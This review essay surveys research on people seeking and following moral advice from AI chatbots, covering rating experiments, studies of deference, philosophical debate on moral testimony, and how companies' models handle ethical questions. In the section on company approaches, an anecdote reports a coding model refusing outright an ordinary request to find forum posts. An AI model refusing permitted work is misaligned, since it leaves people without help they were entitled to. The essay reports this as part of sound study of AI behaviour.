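Workers seem to think in terms of tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers on 844 tasks from their own occupations and found that they welcomed automation for some of them, particularly where it would free time for more valuable work. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they would and wouldn't use AI for, and many accepted it for some parts of a job but not others. One lecturer would let AI supply the key points for a lecture but not write the whole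 thing, because then it would no longer be her contribution. A marketer would let it extend an existing promotional image but not create an entire show poster.

A few personal items in Eriksson's list are the closest these surveys come to the moral questions people bring to a chatbot. Using AI to help resolve personal conflicts scored 3.79. Asking it for relationship advice and following it without consulting a human scored 3.52, and relying on it for spiritual guidance scored 3.03. All three scores are below neutral but well above the 1.85 for criminal sentencing.

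## Do people also reject moral advice from AI?

Eriksson's participants were lukewarm about following an AI's relationship advice, but many people ask chatbots for such advice anyway. This suggests that people object less strongly to machine advisers than Bigman and Gray's participants objected to CompNet.

### How often people ask

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and one in ten say they use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a survey for Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27 percent of adult internet users had used a language model for at least one personal purpose in the previous six months, a broad category that included amusing oneself. Of that group, 53 percent agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about 14 percent of all adult internet users.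 Ngo (2026), in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*, reports a somewhat higher share for Singapore.

The companies' own figures are lower, partly because they count conversations or messages, not people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6 percent of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics but ranked below the top four (health, careers, relationships and money), the smallest of which made up 11 percent of the requests for guidance. Conversations mainly about ethics were therefore at most about 7 in every 1,000 of all those sampled. OpenAI groups relationship advice with casual chat and personal reflection, and Newsday reports that this category had reached 9 percent of ChatGPT messages by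 June.

Counts like these miss a lot of moral advice. A woman's question about whether to tell her sister about an affair would probably be counted under relationships. Anthropic also left out questions that asked for an opinion in general terms, which would exclude a question like "Is it wrong to eat meat?"

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 American adults about how often they seek moral advice from chatbots. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples, although religious leaders have warned against relying on AI for guidance. The most likely explanation is that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often. How often participants sought it from 13 other sources, none of them religious, accounted for most of the link. Seeing chatbots as trusted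 moral authorities accounted for a smaller part.

Asking a chatbot is weak evidence of preferring one, though. In the Elon survey, 71 percent of personal users agreed that AI gives them good advice, but only 46 percent had a lot of trust or complete trust in the information and advice they got. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent said friends and family and 11 percent said AI. Anthropic notes that some Claude users said they came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

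### When readers don't know who wrote the advice

The most favorable results for AI come from experiments in which people rate moral advice without being told its source. Kurt Gray, who ran the CompNet experiments with Bigman, co-wrote the best-known study of this kind with Danica Dillion and two others.

In Dillion and colleagues' first study, according to The Decoder, participants rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary people, and agreed with them slightly more often. The second study set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In that study, 900 people recruited online rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. Scientific American's *AI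 Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that the raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an online worker skimming a dilemma might wrongly reject an answer that Appiah had thought about carefully. The ratings show that the advice appealed to people who read it quickly, not that it was good. That appeal is still relevant to whether people reject moral advice from AI.

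Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, warn that GPT-4o could have learned from Appiah's published answers, because some of the columns may have appeared before its training data ended. Their own study used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that raters would not just be choosing between two writing styles.

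To address the objection about casual raters, they recruited 100 people online, 69 business students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). One expert never responded, leaving 186 raters. Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error rules out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point.

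The other participants saw both answers and chose the one they found more useful. They picked GPT-4's answer in 57 percent of cases overall. The rate was 59.6 percent in the online group, 55.5 percent among the experts and 51.3 percent among the business students. Only the online group's preference was clearly above chance. The expert figure deserves little weight because it comes from 11 people, and the true rate among experts could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

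### Can readers tell anyway?

Dillion's raters did not know the source, but they may have guessed it, and evidence from similar studies is mixed on whether people can tell. In one study that Meincke and colleagues review, readers could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university undergraduates, but could often tell which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's writing style.

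In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to guess whether short justifications for answers to trolley-style dilemmas and everyday choices came from a person or an AI model, and paid them for each correct guess. The two models were from the GPT-3.5 family, which predates GPT-4. Participants identified the source 64 percent of the time for the older model and 71 percent for the newer one, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models' answers were recognizable by their length, correct spelling and infrequent use of "I". When the researchers had another model shorten the older model's answers and add typos, people found them harder to spot but still did better than chance.

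Participants agreed more with the models than with humans about the harshest dilemmas, such as the footbridge. Eloquence may explain less of this than it seems to, because participants were also judging the yes-or-no answer. The newer model endorsed harmful sacrifices less often than the human writers did, so participants may have agreed with it partly because it gave the popular answer.

### What happens when people know

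Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 642 people, each of whom considered five of the 20 dilemmas. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| What participants saw | What they were asked | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer is more useful? | 46.8% |
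| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer is more useful? | 53.7% |

The difference between the first two rows may partly reflect people overcoming their prejudice once they see what the AI can do, but the question also changed, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone can find ChatGPT's answer more useful on one occasion and still generally prefer moral advice from a human. In the first question, people could also choose a human expert at no cost or delay, an option few people with a moral problem have.

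The last two rows differ only in the labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of disclosure. Naming the sources had a real but modest effect, reducing how often people chose the AI by about 7 percentage points. Even with the labels, people chose the AI over a well-known ethicist nearly half the time.

The labels seem to have raised Appiah's usefulness ratings at least as much as they lowered GPT-4's. His advice averaged about 5.18 out of 7 with labels and 4.94 without them, while GPT-4's averaged about 4.90 with labels and 5.05 without. Some of the effect may therefore come from the prestige of a newspaper's expert, and an answer labeled as an anonymous human's might have gained much less.

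For four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both labeled answers chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. One dilemma was about moving beach gear that someone had left unattended, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. They looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, and it rests on just four dilemmas, but the pattern is a hint that some people who ask a moral question want a direct answer.

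Garcia's participants saw no labels but showed a similar bias, agreeing less with justifications they *believed* a machine had written, whoever the real author was. This result is hard to interpret on its own because the study didn't assign those beliefs at random. A reader who dislikes a justification may assume a machine wrote it, particularly if it is based on the number of lives saved, since people expect AI to be utilitarian. Meincke's experiment assigned the labels at random, and its results support the view that believing a machine wrote the advice lowers people's opinion of it.

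### Agreeing with a machine without trusting it

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied people who had worked with their adviser for three months, whereas participants in online studies rate advice given to strangers by a source they have just met. The participants were 62 American military cadets taking a course that used a simulated command center. The assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

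At the end, each cadet faced an invented war dilemma with five options. At one extreme, all 6 million soldiers would die and all the civilians would live. At the other, all 4 million civilians would die and all the soldiers would live. After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the cadets with the robot, 49 percent changed their answer, compared with 48 percent of those with the human. The groups were so small that a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction would still fit the data. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and most of the cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

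The robot seems to have fared about as well as the human, but the cadets described the two very differently. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another explained that the robot was a program that "does not know moral correctness" and saw only the end goal. Even some cadets who agreed with the robot's recommendation thought it probably had good information but did not credit it with moral reasoning.

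No one who had worked with the human assistant doubted that he was capable of moral judgment, though one cadet called him an idiot. Another could not remember who he was, so three months together may not have created the bond the researchers hoped to study.

The cadets' attitude is consistent. Anyone can check that 4 million deaths are fewer than 6 million, and a cadet who thinks the total is what matters can accept the robot's conclusion without believing it understands why killing is bad. Doubts about the robot's moral authority would matter more if it had given no reason for its recommendation, or if the cadets could not have overruled it.

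### Using advice and handing over the decision

Blind ratings, ratings of labeled text, and willingness to hand over a decision are easy to confuse. Blind ratings measure how convincing or useful people find a text. Ratings of labeled text also reflect what people think of its source, including things the text cannot show, such as whether the adviser has ever had to live with a hard choice. Willingness to hand over a decision also depends on whether the person affected could still reject a bad answer.

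AI does well on the first measure, only a little worse on the second, and much worse on the third. In a YouGov poll, 57 percent of Americans said they definitely would not let AI choose military targets and fire weapons without human review, and 55 percent said the same about letting it decide whether to hire them. Even more, 65 percent, said so about letting it fly a passenger plane they were on, so reluctance to give up human oversight extends well beyond moral questions. Bigman and Gray found the same gap within a single case, where most participants wanted Dr. Jones to hear HealthComp's recommendation but hardly any wanted HealthComp to decide.

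However, calling a machine an adviser does not always make it acceptable. In the life-support experiments, people rated the AI lower even when it only recommended withdrawing treatment. The stakes were higher than in most letters to The Ethicist. A letter writer can also ignore unconvincing advice, whereas an unconscious patient depends on the doctor to do so.

No participants in these studies answered all three questions about the same case, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the loss of control and how much from differences in stakes, wording or participants. But the studies do show that one measure can't substitute for another. Members of a parole board might find a chatbot's memo on a prisoner more useful than a colleague's, think slightly less of it after learning that a chatbot wrote it, and still refuse to let the chatbot vote.

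## Do reasons let people judge for themselves, or do they follow the verdict anyway?

Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice officially still makes the decision, but if they accept its verdict on trust, they have left most of the judging to the chatbot. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to give its reasons, so that people can check them and make up their own minds. Whether this helps depends on how people use the reasons. Philosophers were arguing about what is wrong with moral deference long before chatbots, and the answer determines whether people need this help.

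Suppose you agree to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find that someone online would pay $300. You ask a friend what to do. She tells you to sell it to your uncle but doesn't say why. You trust her, so you accept that this is right and do it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) calls a moral claim given without reasons *pure moral testimony*.

### The case against taking someone's word

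Hills doesn't deny that you can learn a moral truth this way. The complaint concerns what you still lack:

1. The best kind of moral action is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, you have to understand why the act is right.
3. Hearing the verdict alone doesn't normally give you that understanding.
4. So if you act on pure testimony, you may do the right thing, but you fall short of the ideal.

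On this account, moral understanding consists of six abilities. Suppose you should sell the laptop to your uncle because you promised to. If you understand this, you can follow someone's explanation of why, and you can explain it in your own words. You can draw the conclusion from the promise, and if you hear only the conclusion, you can give the promise as the reason. The other two abilities are drawing the conclusion and giving the reason in similar cases, such as when your uncle has since bought another laptop, or when you had only told him you would think about it. You can't tell from your friend's verdict whether either fact changes the answer.

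Hills allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone reliable and do as they're told than to work things out alone. Similarly, a temperate person can stop at one glass of wine, but it doesn't follow that everyone should try.

Howell doubts that deferring keeps you from acting for the right reasons. Sally and Bobby might both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby might then tell the truth because the priest said so, while Sally does it because lying is wrong.

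Howell thinks the problem with deferring lies in character. Generous people have correct beliefs about giving, want to give and feel good about it, and these beliefs, motives and feelings support one another. A belief taken on someone's word doesn't bring the feelings and motives with it, and it has few links to the person's other beliefs. So people who defer are worse off in this respect than people who reach the same belief themselves, even when deferring was the best thing they could do. You can accept on a critic's authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it. Likewise, you can hand your uncle the laptop and resent him for the lost $100.

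To show that understanding isn't all that matters, Howell invents Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the Google Morals app whether causing needless pain is bad, and once he has the answer, he can explain and apply it as well as anyone. He seems to have the abilities Hills describes but still to be missing something. But Urkel is unusual. Most people who ask about the laptop already have feelings about promises and uncles, and a friend's verdict could easily connect with them. Hills similarly replies that a belief taken on trust may fit in with a person's other views and be a first step toward the character Howell describes.

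According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath agrees with Hills that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. But she is better known for asking why deferring to someone on a moral question seems less normal than deferring to a geographer about geography. If moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, as facts about geography do, some people should be better than others at discovering the less obvious ones, and deferring to those people should seem just as normal. Anyone who believes in such moral facts therefore has to explain the difference.

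One explanation is that nobody can identify the experts. To check whether an adviser is usually right about promises, you would already have to know the right answers. Howell replies that you could test the adviser on questions you can judge and then trust it on harder ones. Another explanation, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that deferring on a moral question looks suspicious in the way that deferring to an equal does on any subject. This fits the laptop case well, since your friend probably knows no more about keeping promises than you do.

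### The case for it

David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference* by arguing that you ought to minimize your risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Sometimes another person is more likely than you to answer a moral question correctly, so following them lowers that risk. Deferring is therefore sometimes permissible, and sometimes even obligatory. If you know that you find excuses whenever money is involved, and your friend doesn't, you should probably listen to her about whether you would be cheating your uncle, because wanting to work it out for yourself would be a poor justification for cheating him.

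Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues from ordinary life:

1. There is nothing wrong with asking a friend for moral advice and taking it. A couple planning a wedding, for example, might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents.
2. Taking such advice often just means accepting a moral belief on the friend's word.
3. So there is nothing wrong with moral testimony in general.

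The couple have good grounds for asking, because they stand to gain from one of the answers and the friend doesn't. A friend may also have had more practice at telling fair from unfair, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks that in the cases that disturb us, something other than the deference explains our reaction. For example, a man on the shore of a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it means ruining his new suit. He is right to believe the answer he gets, but it is disturbing that he had to ask.

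The second step is the weak one. Friends usually explain themselves, and if the couple see the point of the explanation, they haven't deferred. But people sometimes just take a friend's word, and it is hard to fault the couple if they do.

A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts Hills's claim that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but points out that you wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring the testimony. You can take a friend's word now and think later about why she was right.

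The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hills and Howell allow that deferring is sometimes best, and Enoch and Sliwa can agree that understanding would be better still. With the laptop, you have time to think and the considerations aren't difficult, so the critics seem right about most people, and Enoch seems right about anyone who can't trust their own judgment when $100 is at stake. Both camps should also accept that if your friend had reminded you that your uncle was counting on you, and you had seen the point, there would be nothing to object to. They should agree, too, that if you do defer, it should be to someone reliable. Experiments can test whether people who take a chatbot's advice weigh the reasons or pay attention to how reliable it is.

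### When the adviser is a chatbot

A chatbot has one of the advantages Sliwa sees in a friend, since it doesn't stand to gain the extra $100. But it may not be reliable. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, soon after its release in late 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded the question several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Enoch's argument gives you no reason to follow an adviser this unreliable.

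In an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people tended to follow the verdict even though it came with reasons. The researchers showed 1,851 Americans an argument for or against sacrificing one person to save others, and analyzed only the responses of the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Those who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. Yet 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because the answers they said they would have given also differed according to the advice they had read.

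A chatbot is also always available, even to someone who asks so often that friends would get tired of it. Howell describes such a person, Gary, who distrusts his own moral intuitions and consults Google Morals whenever a moral question comes up. If the friend who advised you about the laptop has odd views about promises, a few people suffer, but one company's chatbot may give the same odd advice to millions.

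In the chatbot's favor, it can explain its answer immediately and for free, and its reliability matters less if you weigh the reasons it gives. But a chatbot can write plausible reasons for either answer. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasons for both the selfish and the altruistic answer in the laptop case. The reasons for the selfish answer were that an extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that your uncle would probably understand. The reasons for the altruistic answer were that keeping your word builds trust and would be more fulfilling than the money.

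### The same advice from a chatbot and a philosopher

Landes and colleagues used these texts in three experiments. In the first, 189 participants in Britain read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, each followed by four sentences of advice. The advice was always selfish for some participants and always altruistic for others. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants were told that the adviser was ChatGPT and others that it was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. After reading the advice, participants rated what the person in the story should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

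Participants who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The name on the advice made no detectable difference to their answers, even though they rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and found him more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

This experiment alone is not strong evidence that the two advisers were equally influential. It was small, and going by the printed figures, the philosopher's influence could have been 8 points larger or smaller than ChatGPT's. It also had no group that answered without advice, so we can't tell how much either kind of advice changed people's answers. The researchers did not preregister it (publish their analysis plan in advance), though they did preregister the next two experiments.

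### An adviser with a bad record

One line about an adviser's PhD is easy to ignore, so in the second experiment, 490 people got to know their adviser first. They answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then helped test a program called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Each participant asked it twice about a problem someone might face, then read its advice about a dilemma they had seen earlier.

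AdviceAI had hidden instructions to give some participants very useful advice and the others advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant.

Participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless version at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then saw the original dilemma again, this time with the selfish or altruistic advice from the first experiment, and gave a second answer.

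The selfish advice moved answers about 18 points in the selfish direction, whether AdviceAI had previously been sensible or absurd. The altruistic advice moved them the other way, by 6 points after a good record and 11 after a bad one. So people who had seen the bad record were, if anything, slightly *more* influenced, though this could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced the gap of about 24 points between the effects of selfish and altruistic advice by at most about 5 points.

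The size of these shifts probably doesn't apply to moral advice in general, because Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas in which the advice had already worked well in the first experiment. Participants may also have thought that AdviceAI had improved. After reading its final, sensible answer, those who had seen the useless version raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about zero. That was still 30 points below the rating from people who had seen only good advice, but the advice influenced them no less.

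### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

A bad record wouldn't matter to people who simply weighed the reasons in front of them. The third experiment tested whether this was what they were doing. It had 663 participants, all of whom talked to the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. What varied was the support for it:

- **Good reasons:** the same selfish advice as before.
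- **No reasons:** a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral description of the situation to make it equally long.
- **Bad reasons:** a recommendation to sell it for more because, among other things, laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that you will become a legend.

If people weighed the reasons, the good ones should have moved them more than the bare recommendation did, but Landes and colleagues detected no difference. The bare recommendation moved answers 7 points in the selfish direction, while the reasons about squirrels and sentient laptops moved them 7 points in the altruistic direction, against AdviceAI's advice. The researchers had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it.

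Participants' own accounts were different. Those who received good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. Participants also largely rejected the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their answer, although one group had received nothing else.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice, but only after glancing at each piece for obvious faults. If it seems good enough, they let it influence them. People often treat code or a routine email from a chatbot the same way, but the researchers think moral advice deserves more care.

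### The footbridge, with and without an argument

Krügel's team had independently reached a similar result with much higher stakes. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, returned to the footbridge dilemma and to two of the answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. They prepared a second version of each answer by deleting the argument and leaving only the sentence of advice. They again credited the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and counted the 1,269 Americans who correctly identified the adviser and the advice. The final paper, *Justification optional*, appeared in 2026. This is how many participants thought it right to push the man:

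| Adviser | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The gap between the two kinds of advice measures how much the advice influenced people. The gap was no larger when the advice came with an argument, and in ChatGPT's case it was somewhat smaller, though chance could explain that.

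The arguments did affect what people thought of the advice. On a plausibility scale from 0 to 6, participants who had followed ChatGPT rated its advice 4.31 when it included an argument and 3.49 when it didn't. They also found ChatGPT's advice more plausible than identical advice from the moral adviser, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow the advice first and justify it to themselves afterward.

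They argue that people follow the advice because dilemmas are unpleasant and any advice offers a way out. This would apply equally to human advisers, and a chatbot adds to the problem mainly because it is so easy to ask.

The very large gaps should be interpreted with some caution because, as in the 2023 study, there was no group without advice. Counting only people who remembered the advice correctly may also have inflated its apparent influence, since people who ignored the advice are less likely to remember it. But this wouldn't obviously favor advice without an argument over advice with one, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

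### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found the opposite. They adapted Solomon Asch's famous experiments on conformity, in which people hear a group unanimously give a wrong answer before they have to give their own. The 165 participants were recruits at a laboratory in Moscow, and they answered 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In 12 of these, they first heard answers that went against common moral opinion. For one group, the answers came from six actors on a video call. For another, they came from an AI that only stated its choice, and for a third, from an AI that added a sentence or two about an ethical principle. A control group heard no answers at all. (The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which a researcher played at the right moments.)

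The AI that gave reasons influenced participants considerably more than the one that didn't (d = 0.80), and about as much as the six people did. Participants also answered privately in writing. Their spoken answers differed from their written ones 56 percent of the time in the human group, but only 2.6 percent of the time in the group whose AI gave reasons. People apparently went along with the human group to avoid standing out, whereas they agreed with the AI in private too.

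It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by how close participants' answers were to "predicted" answers, which they say they derived from the control group. But they designed the AI's answers to contradict the control group's, so closeness to the control group's answers should indicate resistance to the AI. They may have reversed the control group's answers to get the predicted ones, but they don't explain this. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the AI's answers were rule-based or utilitarian.

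If the result is real, repetition may explain part of the difference from the other studies. Someone who hears a machine give one unpopular answer without a reason may assume there is a reason. After a dozen such answers, they may decide the machine is broken. In interviews, several people who had heard the AI without reasons described it as undertrained. Krügel's participants read only one answer, so they had little chance to reach that conclusion.

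Even then, the extra influence wouldn't show that people were judging for themselves. They may defer to an adviser because it gives reasons, without weighing any of them. Mentioning the principle of double effect, for example, can make an adviser seem qualified. When an interviewer asked one participant who had heard reasons whether the AI knew more about morality than he did, he said yes.

### Does equal persuasion mean deference?

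Landes and colleagues found that good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, and they infer from this that people were deferring. This inference has several weak points.

It is uncertain whether giving reasons made the advice more influential. The printed averages imply that the advice moved people about 10 points with reasons and 7 without, but given the margin of error, the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. Krügel's differences are larger and go in the other direction, which makes a large increase from reasons less likely, but they come from a different dilemma.

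Even the good reasons were fairly weak. They supported the selfish option, and participants in the first experiment had rated the quality of selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. People who find the reasons for breaking a promise to their uncle feeble are right to be unmoved by them. Nobody in these experiments received a bare recommendation to keep the promise, so the experiments don't show whether reasons that people find convincing add anything to a recommendation.

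A bare recommendation might also influence people without their deferring to it. AdviceAI told people to sell for more and then described both offers, which may have led some of them to think again about what they could do with $100 and find the reason themselves. But the absurd advice also mentioned both prices, and people who read it moved the other way. This suggests that people treated the recommendation as evidence about what to do, and a ridiculous recommendation as evidence against what it advised.

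So participants probably did defer, but only partly. In the third experiment, those who received good reasons or no reasons moved from 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, which was still clearly on the uncle's side. They gave AdviceAI's opinion some weight without adopting it. Some philosophers recommend treating expert AI systems this way, and an 8-point shift is not alarming on its own.

The second experiment's result is more worrying, because it is a problem even for defenders of deference. Enoch's and Sliwa's arguments justify following an adviser who is more reliable than you are, but participants who had seen that AdviceAI was unreliable gave its opinion as much weight as participants who had seen good advice. They relied instead on a quick check of the answer, which can't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, since advice to keep the promise and advice to break it both passed.

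The check did catch the squirrels, but a chatbot is much more likely to give a bad reason that sounds sensible, such as that your uncle will probably understand. The experiments didn't compare convincing reasons with subtly bad ones.

### Real choices and longer conversations

Participants answered by moving a slider, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone actually facing the laptop decision would lose either $100 or some of their uncle's goodwill, and might think harder about the advice or look harder for permission to take the money. The footbridge case has higher stakes, but they are also hypothetical. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may defer more on complicated questions, such as those in medical ethics, where it is harder to work out an answer alone.

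The experiments also used old models. The advice about the laptop came from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, and the advice about the footbridge came from the original ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later learned to recognize the trolley problem and stopped recommending either option. Current models could probably write better reasons, but the recommendations without reasons took no skill to write, so there is no obvious reason to expect people to resist them more today.

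The most important difference from ordinary use may be that every participant read one short piece of advice about the dilemma and couldn't respond to it. In a real conversation, you could explain that your uncle is well off, or ask whether a casual agreement counts as a promise. The chatbot could ask you questions instead of giving a verdict. This might help you see the reasons for yourself, but it might also just give the chatbot more opportunities to persuade you.

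Landes and colleagues leave longer moral conversations to future research, and the studies of conversation they cite are about other subjects. In one, Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short exchanges with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, with no detectable fading after two months. Based on research on political persuasion, Landes and colleagues expect that conversation would also make moral advice more persuasive. But a model can use facts to refute a conspiracy theory's claims, whereas you and your uncle may agree on all the facts about the laptop.

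More persuasion wouldn't show whether people judge for themselves, but an experiment could test for the abilities Hills describes. After a conversation about the laptop, participants would explain their answer in their own words and then judge new cases without help, such as one where the uncle has already bought another computer. The researchers could also reveal that they had chosen the chatbot's verdict by tossing a coin. Participants who had understood the reasons for themselves could keep their view, while those who had relied only on the chatbot's word would have to reconsider.

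## How do current models answer moral questions, and how well?

Many people follow a chatbot's moral verdict after only a quick look at the reasons, so it matters a lot how good its verdicts are. AI companies publish some of the rules they want their models to follow, and researchers have tested how the models answer. The strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, but the main studies of moral judgment used earlier ones. The newest models in those studies are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and most of the results come from even older models.

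### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec centers on a chain of command in which the company's rules outrank the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, and those instructions outrank users' requests. OpenAI wants a model to follow this chain rather than pursue the good of humanity on its own initiative. For someone with a moral question, the main promise is that the model will help them make their own decision. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the model should not steer people toward an agenda, but it should criticize their ideas when appropriate. OpenAI has also committed not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

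In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists rule titles from the February 2025 version, and several bear on moral questions. The question of whether abortion is wrong would come under "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which together suggest that the model should describe the main positions fairly. A user's question about whether to sell a laptop to their uncle would come under "Don't be sycophantic" and a guideline about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. Another guideline says that no topic is off limits, apart from some fixed prohibitions, so a model has no reason to refuse a question just because it is moral. "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior" matters when the user's moral problem is whether to break a rule.

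OpenAI has since revised the document. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18 update that clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for personal dilemmas, because a person who asks whether to forgive a friend usually tells only one side of the story.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose research OpenAI has helped to fund, thinks that Anthropic trains its models for open-ended moral reasoning, while OpenAI takes a more legalistic approach that relies more on separate rules and less on judgment. He bases this partly on an anecdote about asking for help finding forum posts by people looking for ways around unjust rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, refused outright, whereas Claude explained its reluctance and then agreed once Lazar had addressed its concerns. Google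 has not made its approach to this stage of training public, so the three companies' documents don't allow an even comparison, and their models' behavior is better evidence.

### Grading without an answer key

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 scored models against reference answers, such as the judgments of people recruited online. This works for extreme cases, but reasonable people disagree about most moral questions of any complexity, and majority opinion doesn't settle who is right.

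The majority's views may not be consistent. Suppose three members of a parole board agree to release a prisoner if and only if he has served long enough and is no longer dangerous. The first member thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the prisoner has served long enough but is still dangerous, and the third thinks the prisoner is no longer dangerous but has not served long enough. Two members believe he has served long enough, two believe he is no longer dangerous, and two would keep him in prison, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

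Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable, an idea they adapt from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable adviser does four things:

- It gives verdicts within the range that reasonable people could accept.
- It supports them with adequate reasons.
- It treats morally similar cases alike.
- When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

Two advisers could disagree about the laptop and both pass, but an adviser would fail if it told you to keep a promise to your uncle and break the same promise to your aunt.

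Of the 69 papers, ten assessed whether models' verdicts were reasonable and 28 whether they were consistent, but none investigated whether a model actually based its verdict on the reasons it gave. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all used short cases in which the writer had already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model.

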